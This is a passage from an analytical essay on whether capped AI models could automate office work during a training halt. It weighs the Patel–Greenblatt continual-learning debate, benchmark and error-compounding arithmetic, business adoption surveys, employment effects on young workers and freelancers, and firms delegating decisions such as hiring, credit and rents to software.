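Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of Patel's essay in a comment below it. He also doubted that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress. But he thought Patel was wrong to treat reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results, as different in kind from human learning. Greenblatt argued that people on the job mostly learn by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that a model could do the same. Current models are worse at judging their own work and need many more examples to learn the same lesson, but he saw these as differences of degree that were shrinking.

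Greenblatt also thought that ordinary fine-tuning would probably fix Patel's transcript problem, but that nobody had yet made fine-tuning into an easy product. He wrote that something other than learning was the obstacle for most useful tasks. Agents in mid-2025 could not match a software engineer given three hours, because they were easily confused. That obstacle is now much smaller, so a lack of learning may hold agents back more than it did during their argument.

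Another critic went further and suspected that current capabilities could displace more than 25% of current jobs, though employment might fall by less because some displaced workers would find new work. On this view, developers could specialise a model in stages. A legal AI company, for example, would train it for law, then for one country's law, then for a particular firm and perhaps a single department. Few companies do this now because the next general model would soon outperform the specialised one.

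Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, made a similar point about investment. He objected that Patel was comparing trained people with models that almost nobody had trained for the job, although employers and governments spend years training a doctor and many new employees cost more than they bring in at first. A halt in AI progress would give companies more reason to pay for adapting models. Suppose a company spends $600,000 to adapt a model and saves $30,000 a month, and so recovers the money in 20 months. It loses money if a better general model replaces the adapted one after a year, but gains $3 million if no better model arrives for a decade. The longer time to recover such investments is probably the best reason to expect more automation during a halt than current use of the same models would suggest.

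Patel answered in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he described a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because the biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way, her next small task will be different, and nobody will pay to build a training pipeline for each task.

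Who is right therefore depends on how often a task repeats. If teaching a model a task costs $50,000 and each use saves $5, the training pays for itself after 10,000 uses. A large insurer might reach that in a week, while a laboratory with 200 slides a year would need 50 years. Patel's example is convincing for small organisations and for work that changes daily, but much less so for claims departments, call centres and tax offices, which employ many people to do similar tasks.

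### What would happen if someone solved continual learning

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo replied with even odds on the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up AI research. A halt that stopped automated research would remove his reason for the earlier date, but people might still discover how to make AI learn this way. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, told Patel that AI's inability to learn on the job felt like a limitation that holds until someone finds a "magic trick", as happened with step-by-step reasoning.

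A cap on training compute would still limit such a trick if governments counted learning on the job as training. Patel expects the largest gains to come from many copies pooling what they learn, so that one AI in effect learns every job. If a million copies each trained a single shared model on as much experience as a person has in a day, they would reach the treaty's limit of 10²³ FLOP in less than a day. An agent that learned by keeping written notes would not count toward the limit, because its weights would not change.

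### Patel's own tests in late 2026

Todd found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. Claims about mid-2025 models therefore need checking against newer models, using the tests in Patel's essay.

Patel's main example is his taxes. He offered an even bet that by 2028 AI could do the taxes of his small business as well as a competent manager could in a week. It would have to find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices, fill in the form and send it to the tax authority. Douglas and Bricken had forecast that AI would be able to do something similar by the end of 2026.

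Surge AI's *DAYJOB* comes closest to testing this. It gives agents 50 professional tax assignments, with about 36 files each. The agents must also spot issues that the client may have overlooked. An attempt passes if it earns at least 95% of the marks. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%. The assignments include estates, partnerships and international tax, so many are harder than Patel's return. But the agent already has the client's records and doesn't need to chase anyone for an invoice.

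A human accountant might also fail some of them. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that accountants at a prestigious firm forgot to include his city tax, and he thinks almost nobody with complicated taxes files a perfect return. Surge AI's leaderboard doesn't include a human score.

Specialised products seem to do better on simpler returns. *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee* (Gaetano, 2026) reports the company's claim that its agent handles nearly every part of preparing an individual American return, including parts that require context. The guarantee may let an accounting firm check less. But the claim about the agent is the vendor's own, and preparing a return from a client's papers is only part of Patel's task. *CCH Axcess Adds Agentic AI for Tax Preparation* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the tax agents in that product give professionals a stronger starting point for review. A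 preparer could lose work to either product while the accountant who signs the return keeps theirs.

Patel's other test is whether AI can do his video editor's job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026), he said that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". By then he had already given AI part of the production work. In a sponsor's message accompanying *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that when his editor posts a rough cut, an AI agent matches Patel's notes to the exact moments in the transcript. An advertisement is weak evidence of the agent's quality, but the editor kept the job while AI took over one task, which fits Patel's original prediction.

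In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel writes that he now expects superintelligence by 2030. He bases this on AI automating AI research and producing much better successors, a process that a halt is meant to prevent. So his new forecast does not contradict his view of what a fixed set of models could do.

### What notes and job-specific training achieve

Agents now often keep notes or summaries between sessions. In 2025 Patel complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would undo an improvement the two had made together, because its summary of the session omitted the reason for the change. Zvi Mowshowitz suggested writing the reason into the code as a comment, as programmers do for each other. This works when someone can put the knowledge into words and the agent then follows it.

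Agents still often fail to follow written instructions. Surge AI tests whether they can do office tasks according to a 100-page company handbook, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 52.3%. Agents might do better with their own notes, which could be shorter and more relevant than a handbook. But a company that wrote down everything its clerks know could not rely on today's agents to apply it.

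Feedback has similar limits. For Epoch AI's newsletter article *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rewrite one of his earlier articles from the same data, then gave it about forty comments over two rounds. Claude added the missing graphs and links but introduced new problems, and the staff member concluded that he would rather start from scratch. That was in February, and newer models would probably do better. But the correction covered only one session, and a human colleague would also have remembered the comments for the next article.

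There is less public evidence about training a model for a particular employer. Scores on Surge AI's finance assignments rose from 23.8% for Claude Opus 5 to 42.5% for Opus 5.5, and scores on its healthcare assignments rose from 22% to 48.3%. These increases could come from training on similar work, which a cap might allow, or from a better general model, which it might not. Patel takes developers' spending on such training as a sign that they expect their models to keep learning poorly on the job. He argues that it would be strange to train models on every piece of office software in advance if they could soon learn it while working. His inference is reasonable, but developers could also find it cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every customer teach it.

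### How errors compound

An agent that usually gets each step right can still fail most long jobs. If a job has 50 steps, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and any error ruins the result, the chance of finishing correctly is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

| Steps in the job | 98% reliable per step | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 36% | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | 2% | 13% | 82% |

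Small improvements in reliability therefore make a large difference to long jobs. For the same reason, an AI agent's time horizon can mislead an employer. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) cites a very uncertain estimate by METR that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person around 12 hours. If errors occurred at a constant rate, the same agent would reach 80% success only on tasks of just under four hours, and 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes.

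AI may do worse at real work than on METR's benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI can complete with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based task lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google.

The calculation assumes that nobody corrects a mistake. An agent that notices and fixes nine out of ten of its errors raises its effective reliability from 98% to 99.8% per step, and its chance of completing 50 steps from 36% to 90%. Coding agents can do this because they can run the code and see it fail. Agents also tend to fail on particular kinds of step, as GPT-5's results on METR's tasks suggest, and an employer who knew which kinds could give those steps to a person.

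Employers rarely know in advance where a model will make mistakes, so they check everything. Tawil points out in *The AI Labor Debate* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, that even if a model is right 99% of the time, people may still have to check all of its work. Checking a legal brief for invented cases or a financial model for a wrong formula can take nearly as long as writing it. Inspecting a random sample is enough when each error does little harm, as with misfiled emails, but not when one error can lose a lawsuit.

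### How the remaining tasks limit the gain

Suppose AI instantly does the tasks that fill 80% of a claims clerk's day. The clerk can then spend the whole day on the remaining tasks and handle at most five times as many claims. In general, if AI takes over a share *a* of the time each unit of work requires, output per worker rises by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − *a*).

| Share of time automated | Maximum output per worker | Staff needed for the same output |
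|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 50 of 100 |
| 80% | 5× | 20 of 100 |
| 90% | 10× | 10 of 100 |
| 99% | 100× | 1 of 100 |

Automating 80% of a person's work would let them produce five times as much, but only 3.6 times as much if they spend a tenth of the time saved checking the results.

Automating 80% of the work can raise output at most fivefold, but it also lets an insurer with a fixed number of claims manage with 20 clerks instead of 100. People often cite the limit on output as a reason why AI will not transform the economy quickly. For gradual disempowerment, though, the reduction in staff matters more than the increase in output.

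Whether the other 80 keep their jobs depends on demand. If labour is the only cost and competition forces employers to pass the saving on to customers, the price falls by 80%. Economists measure customers' response with the price elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 1, customers buy five times as much and all 100 clerks stay. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy about 2.2 times as much, which leaves work for 45. Tawil quotes the economist David Autor, who sees almost limitless demand for healthcare, education and computer code, but doubts that companies would become twice as litigious if lawyers cost half as much. Demand for handling car insurance claims would not grow much either, because it depends on the number of crashes.

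The fivefold limit also assumes that every claim needs the same mix of tasks. Economists' standard model of production lets a company use more of what has become cheap and less of what has stayed expensive. An insurer, for example, might run far more document checks and interview fewer claimants. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily a company can do this, and is 0 if the mix is fixed. When AI makes 80% of the original cost free, the maximum gain is 5 raised to the power 1 ÷ (1 − elasticity) for elasticities below 1. The maximum rises from fivefold at an elasticity of 0 to 25-fold at 0.5, and there is no limit at 1 or above.

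O-ring models describe the opposite situation, in which nearly every task is essential. They are named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, and in them one badly done task can ruin the value of all the rest. Suppose an analyst charges $1,000 to check a contract and AI charges $10, but AI is one percentage point more likely to miss a fatal clause. The extra risk costs $10,000 on average for a $1 million deal, so the buyer should pay the analyst, but only $50 for a $5,000 deal, so the buyer should use AI. If this is right, under a cap people would keep the high-stakes work while AI took the routine work, even where both involved the same skills.

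Bottlenecks can also move. Epoch AI's staff used to prepare for podcasts mainly by thinking of questions. If AI became better at that, they would concentrate on following up interesting answers during the recording. The author suspects this can go on for a surprisingly long time, because people often discover what else a job involves only after automating the obvious part.

Companies can respond by changing the job. Rohit, a commenter quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, asked whether the economy needs humanlike labour, or whether companies can find other workflows for the labour that AI provides. The insurer that has one clerk interview claimants for ten is doing this, but some work is hard to divide this way. Tawil gives the example of a financial manager who could leave the modelling to AI but, before investing, wants to know the assumptions behind it or have an analyst who can defend them. Factories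 took more than forty years to reorganise around electricity, but a halt in AI progress might also last that long.

### Checkable and open-ended work

AI tends to do best on tasks with easily checked answers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between its performance on such tasks and on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Under a cap that allows post-training, the gap could widen, since easily checked tasks are also easier to train on.

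Pass-or-fail judgements may exaggerate the gap. For *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a researcher gave the same hard-to-check research task to 12 models released over three years. An ability that seemed to appear suddenly had been improving steadily, with partial progress visible years earlier. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues likewise warn that benchmarks can overstate what AI can do in use but can also understate it, partly because testers allow small budgets and little time.

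Much office work falls between these extremes. An insurer can automatically verify a claimant's policy number but may never learn whether the claimant is lying.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Patel considers this explanation an excuse. He wrote in December 2025 that if models were as capable as people, companies would take them on faster than they hire staff, because a model can read a firm's entire message history in minutes. If he is right that a lack of capability is holding AI back, a cap that stopped models improving would preserve most office jobs. But if slow organisations are the main obstacle, automation could continue for decades under such a cap.

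### Where the experts stand

Tawil sorts expert opinion on AI and work into three groups.

| Group | Examples | When AI will do many work tasks reliably | Strength of job creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | Dario Amodei, Anton Korinek | Within 5 to 10 years | Weak |
| Patient | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor, Daron Acemoglu | More than 10 years | Moderate |
| Excited | Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan, David Autor | Views vary | Strong |

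The groups' predictions are for a world without a cap. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. But the case for alarm depends on larger training runs and automated AI research, both of which a strict halt would stop. Someone could be alarmed about AI in general and still think that the permitted models would do little harm to jobs.

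The patient view holds up better if AI progress stops, since its supporters already expect errors and slow reorganisation to delay automation. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets out this view and compares AI to electricity and the internet. Factories did eventually reorganise around electricity, so slow automation could still have very large effects over a long halt. The excited view depends least on the models. Its supporters expect people to spend the savings from automation on other things that need human work, and fixed models would leave more of that work for people.

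*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), a joint statement by members of opposing camps, predicts that AI will keep failing at routine real-world tasks through at least 2029 because of rare errors, even as it reaches the top scores on existing benchmarks. The prediction does not apply if strong artificial general intelligence arrives, which a cap would make less likely.

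### What each side must show

Nearly all the evidence so far combines the effects of better AI and better use of it, because a company that automates more work this year than last has usually changed models in between. To support Douglas and Bricken, researchers would have to keep one model fixed, spend two or three years adapting it to real jobs, and show that it took over most of the work in them. A downloadable model would suit this test, since no developer could replace it halfway through. Teaching the model a new task would also have to become cheap enough to be worthwhile for work that only a few people do. And employers would have to stop checking most of the results without losing more to errors than they saved in wages.

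Patel's side would have to show that the fixed model's performance levels off after the first months of notes, examples and extra training. If it did, the same people would still be correcting the same sorts of mistakes, and companies that reorganised around the model would end up rehiring for the tasks it could not do. Showing that AI fails at jobs as employers now define them would not be enough, because a company with decades to adapt can define them differently. A claims department would be a better test than a podcast because its work repeats often enough to justify the training and its records show which decisions customers later overturned.

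## How far businesses have adopted AI, and what has happened to jobs

A quarter of American businesses use AI, and so far the effect on total employment has been too small to see in most data. The data give some clues about whether weak models or slow organisations are limiting automation.

### Why surveys disagree about adoption

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In the latest results, 25.0% had, and 28.2% expected to be using it within six months, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

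Other surveys give figures from 16% to almost 90%. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports how often American employees use AI at work. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) presents a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three surveys from late 2025, including one of business executives.

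| What the figure counts | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at work daily | August 2026 | 16% | Gallup |
| Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | Late 2026 | 25% | Lichtenberg |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a week | August 2026 | 32% | Gallup |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | August 2026 | 53% | Gallup |
| Workers whose employer has adopted AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
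| Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI | May to June 2026 | 89% | Tinkoff and colleagues |

Allen thinks the main reason for such differences is that some surveys count firms and others count workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI more than small firms do. If 99 shops with five employees each do not use AI and one insurer with 600 employees does, only 1% of the firms use AI, but 55% of the workers have an employer that uses it.

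Counting workers instead of firms explains only part of the difference between surveys. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used extra questions that the Census Bureau added to its survey between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. That is still far below the 78% that executives reported at about the same time. The executives may have counted smaller uses of AI, and Allen suggests that senior leaders may feel pressure to say their companies are using it.

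The wording of survey questions also affects measured adoption. The Census Bureau used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services", which was meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Since November 2025 it has asked about AI "in any business function". Under the new question, reported use among manufacturers jumped from about 5% to 12%. Comparing a 2024 figure with a current one therefore overstates how fast AI has spread. Measured only with the new wording, use rose from 18% to 25% in about 11 months.

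The figures based on counts of workers are probably more relevant to gradual disempowerment than the 25% figure, because large organisations employ most people and make many of the decisions that affect them.

### Why using AI is not mass economic delegation

A business can count as an AI user if its marketing team asks a chatbot for slogans. Mass economic delegation would require most large organisations to hand over most of their office work to AI, and the authority to make decisions.

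Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Individual workers mainly used it to write text, analyse documents and look things up. While 66% of firms used AI to help people with their tasks, only 2% reported cutting jobs because of it.

About half of employees told Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI. In those organisations, 65% said AI had made them more productive, but only 14% (about 7% of all employees) strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* likewise finds the benefits mostly in individual tasks, not in how the whole workplace runs.

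In the McKinsey survey, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. That share was about the same a year earlier, although more organisations now use AI widely. Tinkoff and colleagues classify only 6% of respondents as high performers, meaning they credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit and call its value significant.

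But profit is a poor measure of delegation. If one insurer uses AI to halve the cost of handling a claim, its profit rises. If every insurer does, competition may force them to cut premiums, and profits may return to their old level even though AI now does half the work. The number of cases that AI finishes or decides without a person would be a better measure, but none of these surveys reports it.

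Companies have underestimated their use of AI and overestimated how often it would shrink their workforces. Use of AI in the Census survey is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but a year later only 14% reported that it had. So managers seem to find it easier to start using AI than to do without the people who used to do the work. Even so, 39% now expect AI to shrink their workforce in the coming year.

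### Layoffs and total employment

Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Lichtenberg. That is about one in 700 of the 148 million American jobs covered by OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026). The count excludes jobs lost when companies stop replacing people who leave. It may also include cuts that companies would have made anyway but blamed on AI.

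Announced cuts have not risen steadily either. Another count, by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, reached a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 and fell to 1,265 in October. Goldman's own model, which is meant to include jobs that never appear in an announcement, estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June.

So far, building data centres has added more jobs than companies say AI has removed. Goldman estimates that employment in the related construction work is 319,000 above trend. These jobs end when the buildings are finished, and a treaty that limited chip production would leave fewer data centres to build. A halt could therefore cut construction jobs before it protected the jobs that AI threatens.

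Payroll records also show little overall change. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

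In a March 2026 study for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory used a large government survey to compare unemployment rates between the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI and the 30% who had none. The gap has barely changed since the release of ChatGPT. Their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would have caught a doubling of unemployment among exposed workers from 3% to 6%, but not a rise to 3.5%.

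In a 2025 Danish study, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked workers' answers about chatbot use to official records of their pay and hours, and found little change in either. This method is more direct than comparing occupations by a score of their exposure to AI, because the researchers knew which workers used it. But the data predate today's AI agents, and people or workplaces that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that hide its effect.

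*AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that output per worker is climbing fast in some American industries that use a lot of AI, while their payrolls shrink. Goldman sees weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. It also finds that industries that use more AI tend to have weaker job growth, which could mean that AI is replacing people or that struggling industries are turning to AI to save money.

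### Young workers

The clearest sign of an effect on jobs is among early-career workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations.

This does not mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three:

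0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81, or 19% lower

So nearly half of the gap comes from growth in jobs that AI affects less. The gap was 15% on the same measure in July 2025 and has kept widening since. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

Employers produced this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, but was flat or rising where AI mostly helps people do their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace knowledge learned from books but make knowledge gained from experience more valuable.

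The researchers stress that their figures are descriptive and do not prove that AI caused the change. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Higher interest rates could have reduced technology hiring at the same time, although the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and remains when the researchers exclude technology firms.

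Anthropic's study found something similar in different data. The share of young people starting a new job in an unexposed occupation stayed at about 2% a month, while the share starting one in the most exposed occupations fell by 14% compared with 2022, a drop that was only just statistically significant. Slower hiring has had no visible effect on the unemployment rate, possibly because some of those who were not hired stayed in their old jobs or went back to school, and so do not count as unemployed.

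Older workers seem to have more trouble after losing a job to AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that people aged 35 and over are hit hardest, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer. This can be true even if AI also reduces the number of young workers. An employer could keep its experienced staff and stop hiring beginners, while the few older people it dismisses find that other employers have less need for them.

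### Freelancers

Freelance markets should react faster than ordinary employment, because a client can stop buying a service without dismissing anyone. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers, who completed 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. It compared how demand changed after ChatGPT's release in categories with different exposure scores.

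Contracts in translation, the most exposed category, fell by 7.0% relative to a category with no exposure, and by 9.6% in the final year of the data. The average freelancer's exposure was about a third of translation's, so the 7.0% estimate implies a relative fall of about 2% for them. The study includes only people who worked on Upwork in 2022 and still had a visible profile in March 2026. Leaving out people who had closed their accounts probably makes the estimated fall too small.

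In categories exposed to AI, a freelancer's education, experience and reviews also predict demand less well than they used to, while price predicts it better. Siddiq and Zhang think clients may expect AI to even out the quality of the work, and so see less reason to pay for a better freelancer. People could lose bargaining power this way without losing work. For example, a translator may get as many contracts as before but have less influence over her clients if they can easily replace her with someone cheaper.

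*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by OpenAI and Upwork staff, compares how people use ChatGPT with what clients ask freelancers to do. In 43 of 63 categories, freelance work lost share where people used ChatGPT relatively heavily, or gained share where they did not. In 14 of the other 20, freelance work lost share even though ChatGPT use was relatively low, so something else must have reduced demand.

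On Upwork, postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall, while video and animation gained share. This pattern roughly matches AI's strength in text and weakness in video.

Chin and colleagues also report that clients who ask for AI skills or tools offer budgets about 52% higher than other clients in the same category and month. Freelancers hired by the hour on these projects work about 41% more hours at nearly the same rate. Cheaper AI may be leading clients to attempt bigger projects, or clients with bigger projects may be more likely to mention AI. Both companies also benefit if people believe AI creates work for freelancers.

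### Whether the models or the organisations are the obstacle

AI could speed up around 90% of the tasks in some office occupations, yet most businesses don't use it and few have cut jobs. Patel thinks this is because the models fall short. OpenAI argued in a January 2026 report that the models could already do far more, but organisations change slowly. Tinkoff and colleagues also write that the limiting factor is "increasingly the organization's ability to absorb change".

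OpenAI sells AI and McKinsey sells advice on reorganising companies, so both have a commercial interest in this explanation, though some evidence supports it. Nearly three quarters of the high performers in McKinsey's survey had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with one quarter of other respondents. Gallup found that employees whose managers actively support AI are 1.7 times as likely to use it at least a few times a week. But companies whose work suits AI have more reason to redesign it, and a manager may support AI because it already works well for the team.

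Bonney and colleagues found that firms that built AI into their business functions and invested in it tended to reduce employment. Once the researchers accounted for this, workers' own use of AI for particular tasks was not linked to job reductions. This suggests that current models can replace some people once a company reorganises around them, but that giving everyone a chatbot does little to reduce employment. However, the firms that invested may have been the ones already planning to shrink.

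Some jobs may survive for reasons unrelated to either explanation. OpenAI points out that customers may want to deal with a person, that institutions may require someone to be accountable, and that lower costs may increase demand for the work. If a court requires a human judge, the reason is its rules rather than slow adoption or the limits of current models. Cost is another obstacle, though falling prices could remove it during a halt. One in five respondents to McKinsey's survey said their organisation limits its use of AI because of operating costs.

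Several observations could help separate the two main explanations:

| Observation | If the models fall short | If organisations are slow |
|---|---|---|
| A much better model comes out | Companies that already use AI quickly give it more work | Their use grows at about the same rate as before |
| New companies start without old procedures | They need nearly as many staff as established rivals | They need far fewer staff and win customers |
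| Companies cut staff and rely on AI | Many rehire | Few rehire |
| Early adopters reorganise fully | Their use levels off well below full automation | Their use keeps growing and others catch up |

New companies probably offer the most informative evidence, because researchers could study them now. A new insurer, for example, has no old software to replace and no claims staff to dismiss. If it can handle as many claims as an established insurer with a tenth of the clerks, the models are good enough for claims work, and the established insurer has been slow to adopt them. If it ends up hiring almost as many clerks, the models aren't good enough yet. The comparison is fair only if both insurers handle equally difficult claims, since a new company can choose to insure only simple cases.

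Both explanations are probably right, for different kinds of work. The models are weak at cases with missing evidence, but many companies could automate far more of their routine correspondence than they do.

### What slow adoption means in a long halt

During a long halt, AI could keep spreading along the S-shaped curve that new technologies often follow, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once few non-users remain. In a simple model of this, the odds of use (the share of businesses that use AI divided by the share that do not) grow at a constant rate. Today the odds are 25% ÷ 75%, or 1 to 3.

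If the odds double every three years, they reach 8 to 3 after nine years, meaning that 8 of every 11 businesses, or 73%, use AI. The table also includes a much slower case, and one that starts from 5%, which illustrates how the delegation of office work might spread if it has barely begun.

| Years into the halt | Starts at 25%, odds double every 3 years | Starts at 25%, odds double every 10 years | Starts at 5%, odds double every 3 years |
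|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 5% |
| 9 | 73% | 38% | 30% |
| 20 | 97% | 57% | 84% |
| 30 | Over 99% | 73% | 98% |

Slow adoption makes a large difference after nine years and a much smaller one after thirty. Starting from 5% adoption instead of 25% delays the same curve by about eight years. A five-year halt might end before much delegation took place, but much delegation would probably take place during a halt as long as the one Scher and colleagues have in mind.

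Three years may be a cautious assumption. The rise from 18% to 25% in about 11 months increased the odds by half, and at that pace they would double roughly every year and a half. But models improved throughout those months, which probably led some businesses to start using AI, and a cap would remove that incentive.

Companies could also shed much of their workforce without layoffs. If an insurer has 100 clerks, and a tenth of them retire or change jobs each year without being replaced, it will have 39 after nine years and 12 after twenty. Even if it replaced half of those who left, it would have only 36 after twenty years. The payroll data suggest that employers are adjusting in roughly this way, by hiring fewer beginners. A government that tracked only layoffs could miss most of the decline in jobs.

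Recessions could speed up job losses from AI. Goldman's economist Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace one in 11 workers, and finds that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If that pattern holds, job losses from AI are small today partly because there has been no recession. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, so the next downturn may be close. A halt of several decades would almost certainly include more than one recession.

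The curve assumes that every business will eventually find AI worth using, but it is much less safe to assume that businesses will eventually delegate all office work to it. If permitted models can reliably finish only 40% of that work, delegation will level off near 40% however long the halt lasts, unless companies find better ways to use the models.

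## Decisions that companies and governments hand to AI

Organisations may stop delegating more tasks to AI where the models stop working reliably, but they can still give it authority beyond that point. An organisation can let software decide cases even if the software decides them badly, as long as it is cheap and fast and most of the harm from its errors falls on others.

Suppose an insurer pays a clerk $20 to decide a claim. Software would do it for $1 but would decide 10 more claims in every 100 wrongly. If each wrong decision does $500 of damage, the extra errors cost $50 a claim, more than the $19 saved. An insurer that had to pay for all this damage would keep the clerk. But if only one in five wronged customers complains successfully, the insurer pays $10 a claim for the extra errors and gains $9 by switching. Keeping the clerk saves the insurer money only if it bears more than 38%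 of the damage. Switching would become more profitable with a better model, but also with the same model if fewer customers pursued their complaints.

### Hiring, credit and rents

Companies handed decisions to software long before they had language models. In hiring, they do so mainly for speed. The restaurant chain Chipotle has used a bot to cut the time it takes to hire someone from 12 days to 4, according to its chief operating officer. Applicants bear most of the harm if such a system rejects the wrong people. Derek Mobley, an American jobseeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023, saying that more than 100 employers using its screening tools had turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In May 2025 a federal judge let other applicants over 40 join the case, without deciding whether the software discriminates. Workday denies that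 its software makes hiring decisions.

A German lender refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023, the European Union's highest court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

The design of the software can also shift authority. RealPage sells a program that recommends rents to landlords. According to the US Justice Department's 2024 complaint against the company, landlords could set the program to accept recommendations automatically, while staff who wanted a different rent had to justify it. RealPage settled the case without admitting wrongdoing. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Amazon had moved much of its retail forecasting and ordering from employees to algorithms.

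Most of this software takes far less training compute than a language model, so it would stay legal even in the models-withdrawn case. Language models also automate decisions that depend on reading, such as whether a complaint letter is justified.

### An AI that runs a shop

Running a business involves many kinds of decisions that nobody can list in advance. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. In 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop on a San Francisco street with an agent called Luna as its manager.

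| Shop | Model | Result | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, early 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lost money | Restocked the fridge |
| Office shops in three cities, late 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Few loss-making weeks | Approved purchases, delivered goods, sorted out mistakes |
| Street shop, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $100,000 in funds fell to $60,000 | Served as legal employer, reviewed a dismissal, handled goods |

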